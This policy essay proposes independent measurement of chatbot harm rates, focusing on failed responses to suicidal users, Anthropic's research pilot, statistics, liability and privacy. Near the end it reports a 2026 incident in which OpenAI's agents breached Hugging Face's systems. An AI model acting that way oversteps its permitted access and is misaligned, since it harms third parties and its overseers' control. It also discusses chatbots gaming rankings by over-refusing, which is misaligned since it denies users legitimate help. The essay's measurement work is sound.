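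Independent measurement takes borderline decisions away from the companies, but they would still control the records and could delete some or keep risky products out of the sample. Everyone would also have to trust one outside body, whose mistakes would affect all the results. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are candidates. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), written by their researchers, describes methods for scanning AI logs but says the field still has no standard approach.

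### What outsiders can measure without the companies

Researchers have started to measure chatbot use independently of AI companies. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combined seven sets of conversations that users had agreed to share. Anka Reuel, one of the project's leaders, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies publish. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the project found that a filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would have removed 48% of the sample, including a disproportionate share of the personal and sensitive ones. The filtered data would therefore miss many of the conversations where a chatbot could do the most personal harm.

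But the AI Observatory has only 24,521 conversations, from about 5,000 people who used 52 different models. At the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, seven or eight of those people would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is far too few to compare companies.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes asking chatbots questions on many topics every day or week and recording the answers. The proposal focuses on political topics, but the method could also detect unannounced changes in how a chatbot responds to people in crisis. It needs no access to private conversations but, like any test, would not measure how often real users come to harm.

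### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

The closest thing so far to independent measurement on a company's own traffic is a pilot that Anthropic began in February 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three studies, by groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study worked like this:

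1. The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions to ask about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user at any point.
2. They tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
4. Claude answered the questions for a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool.
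5. Software tallied the multiple-choice answers and sorted the open-ended ones into clusters of similar answers. It dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
6. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description, then gave the researchers the descriptions and totals. The researchers never saw a conversation.

None of the three groups set out to measure a harm rate. The Stanford group, for example, studied how people work with Claude and found that they gave it consequential tasks in more than half of conversations.

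Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They failed, though Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which should protect privacy but would also make rare harms more likely to disappear from the results.

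Anthropic's contracts let it review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish whatever they found, and Anthropic says the corrections it requested concerned how they described its method. Still, Anthropic picked groups it already knew, paid for the studies and made the final decision about what to release. It withheld a small part of the open-ended results:

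| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question, which Anthropic dropped entirely because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers. Where results described misuse, Anthropic says it redacted only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. The redacted shares would hardly matter in a study of how people use Claude at work, but they could matter a great deal in a study of harm. In each of these studies the share is many times larger than one in 1,000, so the redacted part could contain every instance of a harm that occurs at that rate.

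Anthropic's more important warning is that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. Suppose that 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a real problem, and that this leads Claude to report a serious one in 5% of the others. Claude would report 14,875 problems when there were 2,500. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

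The cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated. The instructions slightly favor descriptions that identify harmful behavior, so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster labeled "overconfidence". Anthropic strongly advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead. An earlier check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but it covered only conversation topics, not judgments about Claude's behavior. The pilot therefore shows that outsiders can study private conversations without seeing them, but not that Claude can count harmful ones accurately.

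### What a cross-company version would still need

The biggest gap is human checking. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. Its own researchers revise their questions over several weeks to deal with this, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. A published harm rate would require trained people to read some real transcripts.

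The companies would also need a common judge, preferably an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that each company could run it on its own servers. If Claude judged ChatGPT's conversations on Anthropic's servers, OpenAI would be giving its users' private conversations to a competitor. The outside body could keep the same version of the open-weight model for years, so that an update to the judge would not look like a change in the chatbots.

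Someone would have to verify that the sample was random and complete. Anthropic's pilot excluded its team and enterprise plans and all use through its API, which other firms may use to run their own chatbots. The outside body would also need the final say over redactions, funding that does not come from the companies, and a legal right to the data so that a company could not withdraw after a bad result.

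Speed is another problem. The pilot took about six months from the first partnerships to publication, and Anthropic calls it slow and resource-intensive. But at least two companies can already produce aggregated statistics without revealing messages. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes such data on how people use ChatGPT through its Signals initiative.

### A pilot measure in full

A first measure could cover faulty responses to suicidal users. The specification below adapts the trial definition given earlier. Its numbers are illustrative.

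| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One account in one week (an account-week) |
| Exposure | Account-weeks in which the user explicitly expresses suicidal thoughts, a plan or an intention, or drops two separate hints |
| Case | The chatbot then encourages suicide, makes an attempt easier or helps hide the danger, or none of its next three replies acknowledges the danger and points to human help |
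| Sample | 1 million random account-weeks per company each quarter |
| Review | Software selects possible cases, then two people judge each one |
| Main rate | Cases per 1,000 at-risk account-weeks |
| Second rate | Cases per million account-weeks of any kind |
| Adjustment | Separate rates by type of user and product, then one common mix |
| Publication | Six weeks after each quarter, whatever the result |

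As in the trial definition, a novelist's character does not count as a user at risk. If a chatbot gives usable detail about suicide methods in a story, reviewers would count it separately, per million account-weeks, and leave it out of any rate whose denominator includes only users at risk. Reviewers could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to each question, so that nobody has to find a fault.

The account-week is a better unit here than the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can seem harmless until read alongside warning signs from an earlier chat. Reviewing a week of an account's chats together would catch many of these cases, and it wouldn't depend on how each app defines a conversation. Reviewers would see which earlier messages the chatbot could use, so that they don't blame it for missing a hint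 it had no access to.

If 0.15% of weekly users are at risk, as OpenAI estimated for explicit signs, the sample would contain about 1,500 at-risk account-weeks. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of at-risk account-weeks and *p* is the share of them with a faulty response. If *p* is 8%, as Mengesha and colleagues assumed for late 2025, reviewers would find about 120 cases. The main rate would be 80 per 1,000, with a margin of 14 per 1,000 (1.4 percentage points), and the second rate would be 120 per million. A difference of less than about two percentage points between two such companies' main rates could easily be due to chance. With a sample of 250,000, the size of Anthropic's studies, the margin would be 2.7 points.

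The 8% comes from deliberately difficult test conversations, so the share in real conversations is probably lower. If it were 2%, reviewers would find about 30 cases, and the margin of 0.7 percentage points would be about a third of the rate. These margins account only for random sampling error, not for cases that the software missed or reviewers misjudged.

The software should flag too many account-weeks rather than too few. If it flagged three for every one truly at risk, reviewers would receive 4,500. Two reviewers would each spend ten minutes reading every flagged account-week, for a total of 1,500 hours a quarter, or about three full-time jobs per company. A third reviewer would settle disagreements. The outside body would employ the reviewers, rotate them among companies and publish how often they agreed.

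Some people in the sample might still be in danger, so reviewers would need a way to alert the company. Anthropic already has procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user safety concern comes from outside its automated detection.

Adjustment should start with separate rates for explicit statements and hints, adults and teenagers, and general assistants and companion apps. Suppose company A fails 6% of at-risk users who make explicit statements and 14% of those who only hint, while company B fails 5% and 12%. If 80% of A's at-risk users are explicit and only half of B's are, A's overall rate is 7.6% and B's is 8.5%, even though B does better with both groups. If both companies' rates are recalculated for a common mix of half explicit and half hinting, A's rate becomes 10% and B's stays at 8.5%. The outside body should publish the unadjusted rates too.

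For the audit, the outside body could slip 400 invented transcripts with known answers into the material the software reads. If the software found 360 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a margin of error of 3 points. Invented transcripts may be easier to spot than real ones, so reviewers would also read a sample that scored just below the software's cutoff. To check the number of users, auditors could compare the company's figure with outside estimates. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, for example, counts unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. The comparison would reveal a large omission but probably not a small one, particularly since many people use phone apps.

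The outside body would name the companies and list the models in use during the quarter, the margins of error and the share of accounts that left no records. It might keep the first year's results private while it corrected its methods, much as New York left hospitals' names out of its first year of data.

Definitions would change at most once a year, with notice. For two quarters before each change took effect, reviewers would score every case under both the old and new versions. If they found 240 cases under the old definition and 180 of those under the new one, the ratio would be 0.75, with a margin of about 0.055. Multiplying the old rates by 0.75 would give a continuous series, which the outside body would publish next to the original figures. Each company would need its own ratio, since a new rule about fiction might affect a companion app more than a coding assistant. A new version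 of the software would need the same overlap. These rules would prevent a repeat of 2015, when a new definition of urinary infections made hospitals appear to improve suddenly.

### Liability, secrecy and privacy

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that fear of lawsuits is the main reason companies don't share records of harm. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that people who sue for damages have to prove a harm, and that a company's own account of its failures could supply the evidence. In March 2026, for example, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, and advises governments to start with security incidents, which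 are less politically contentious.

One answer is a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability for what they report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests one, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbors. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, which is some evidence that safe harbors would help.

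A safe harbor for harm rates should be narrow. It could stop lawyers from using a published rate as proof of negligence but still let an injured family obtain the transcript and the company's internal warnings. Independent measurement would also help, because a company could no longer avoid bad news by not looking for it, though it could still avoid keeping records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear litigation sometimes document less, and GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve.

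Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist because data on how people use chatbots could help competitors. They replied that the market is too concentrated, so consumers would gain even if individual companies did not. That is unlikely to persuade a company that expects to lose customers. A better reply is that competitors could learn very little from a harm rate. If they knew that a company fails 80 in every 1,000 at-risk users, they still could not work out how it trained its model, or even how many users it has. The share of its users who are at risk is more sensitive, because competitors could learn something from it about who those users are.

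User privacy is a harder problem. Anthropic's pilot protected privacy by letting no one read the conversations, but the measure above requires people to read thousands of them on a very painful subject. Software could remove names first, and reviewers could work inside the company's systems, where they could not copy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies already employ people to label conversations, though the work is often traumatic and badly paid. Asking users for consent would be more respectful, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

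The account-week adds to the privacy risk because it links several of one person's conversations. Anthropic relied on separate samples for each study and says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it began to follow users over time. A scheme without human readers would be more private, but nobody could know whether its figures were right.

### Small developers, open models and refusals

Reporting could be too expensive for small companies. New York's RAISE Act largely exempts them through revenue and compute thresholds, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting systems can start small and grow, without huge budgets or new agencies. But size is a poor guide to the danger to vulnerable users, because a companion app may need little computing power and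 still attract many unhappy teenagers.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026), writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object to compute thresholds for a related reason. They are mainly concerned with AI agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them than on compute. They also want the state to provide infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. For small chatbot companies, the outside body could review about 100 at-risk account-weeks a year, which would take about 100 hours at the rates above. If 8% received a faulty response, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. That is too wide to rank companies but narrow enough to identify an app that fails 30% of the time.

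Open-weight models are harder to cover, since anyone can run them privately. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on the cloud services that host them. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, because the original developer often can't see what goes wrong. They also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that locally run models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No reporting scheme would count that kind of use. Strict rules for hosted chatbots could push some risky users toward private models, which would lower published rates without reducing harm.

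A company could also score well by making its model refuse to talk. OpenAI did check for excessive caution when it gave ChatGPT notes about earlier warning signs. It tested whether ordinary conversations got worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. That was an internal test of one feature, so it doesn't show how a company would behave under pressure from a ranking.

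The pilot measure should therefore include a second figure, the share of at-risk account-weeks in which the chatbot ended the conversation or gave only a hotline number. Reviewers would have to distinguish these cases from ones where the chatbot was right to hold firm. Common Sense Media (2026), for example, praises Claude for offering crisis resources and holding firm when testers push back or try to change the subject. The outside body could also test how often each chatbot refuses reasonable requests from nurses and crime writers.

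### Rare disasters and the case for investigations

Harm rates are almost useless for rare catastrophes. If a disaster happens once every ten years, a quarterly rate will be zero 39 times out of 40. Rates also work poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers hide their activity and failed attempts often go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Publishing rates for some harms may also lead companies to neglect others, just as CLABSI reporting drew resources in children's hospitals away from other bloodstream infections.

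The outside body could reduce that neglect by measuring one additional harm each year without announcing it in advance. For catastrophic risks, a separate system for reporting incidents and near misses would be much more useful. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so they offer many more chances to learn.

GovAI would concentrate on investigations. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The limited voluntary investigation that followed produced concrete safety lessons but left important questions unanswered. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends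 that developers be required to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the most serious ones. Developers would then have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they carried them out.

GovAI is right that engineers can learn more from one good investigation than from a rate, since a rate of 80 per 1,000 doesn't show why the chatbot failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that regulators could make such investigations rigorous and comparable across developers, whereas outsiders can't analyze reports that companies keep private. But an investigation of one death can't show how many people the same failure affects, or whether the fix worked for everyone else.

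The pilot measure could also supply cases to investigators, who mostly see the failures that someone noticed when they depend on news reports and lawsuits. It would give them about 120 confirmed cases per company each quarter, drawn at random, including many that neither the user nor the company had recognized. Wei and Heim's findings suggest that these investigators should work separately from any agency that can punish the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim believe this makes companies more willing to cooperate with it.
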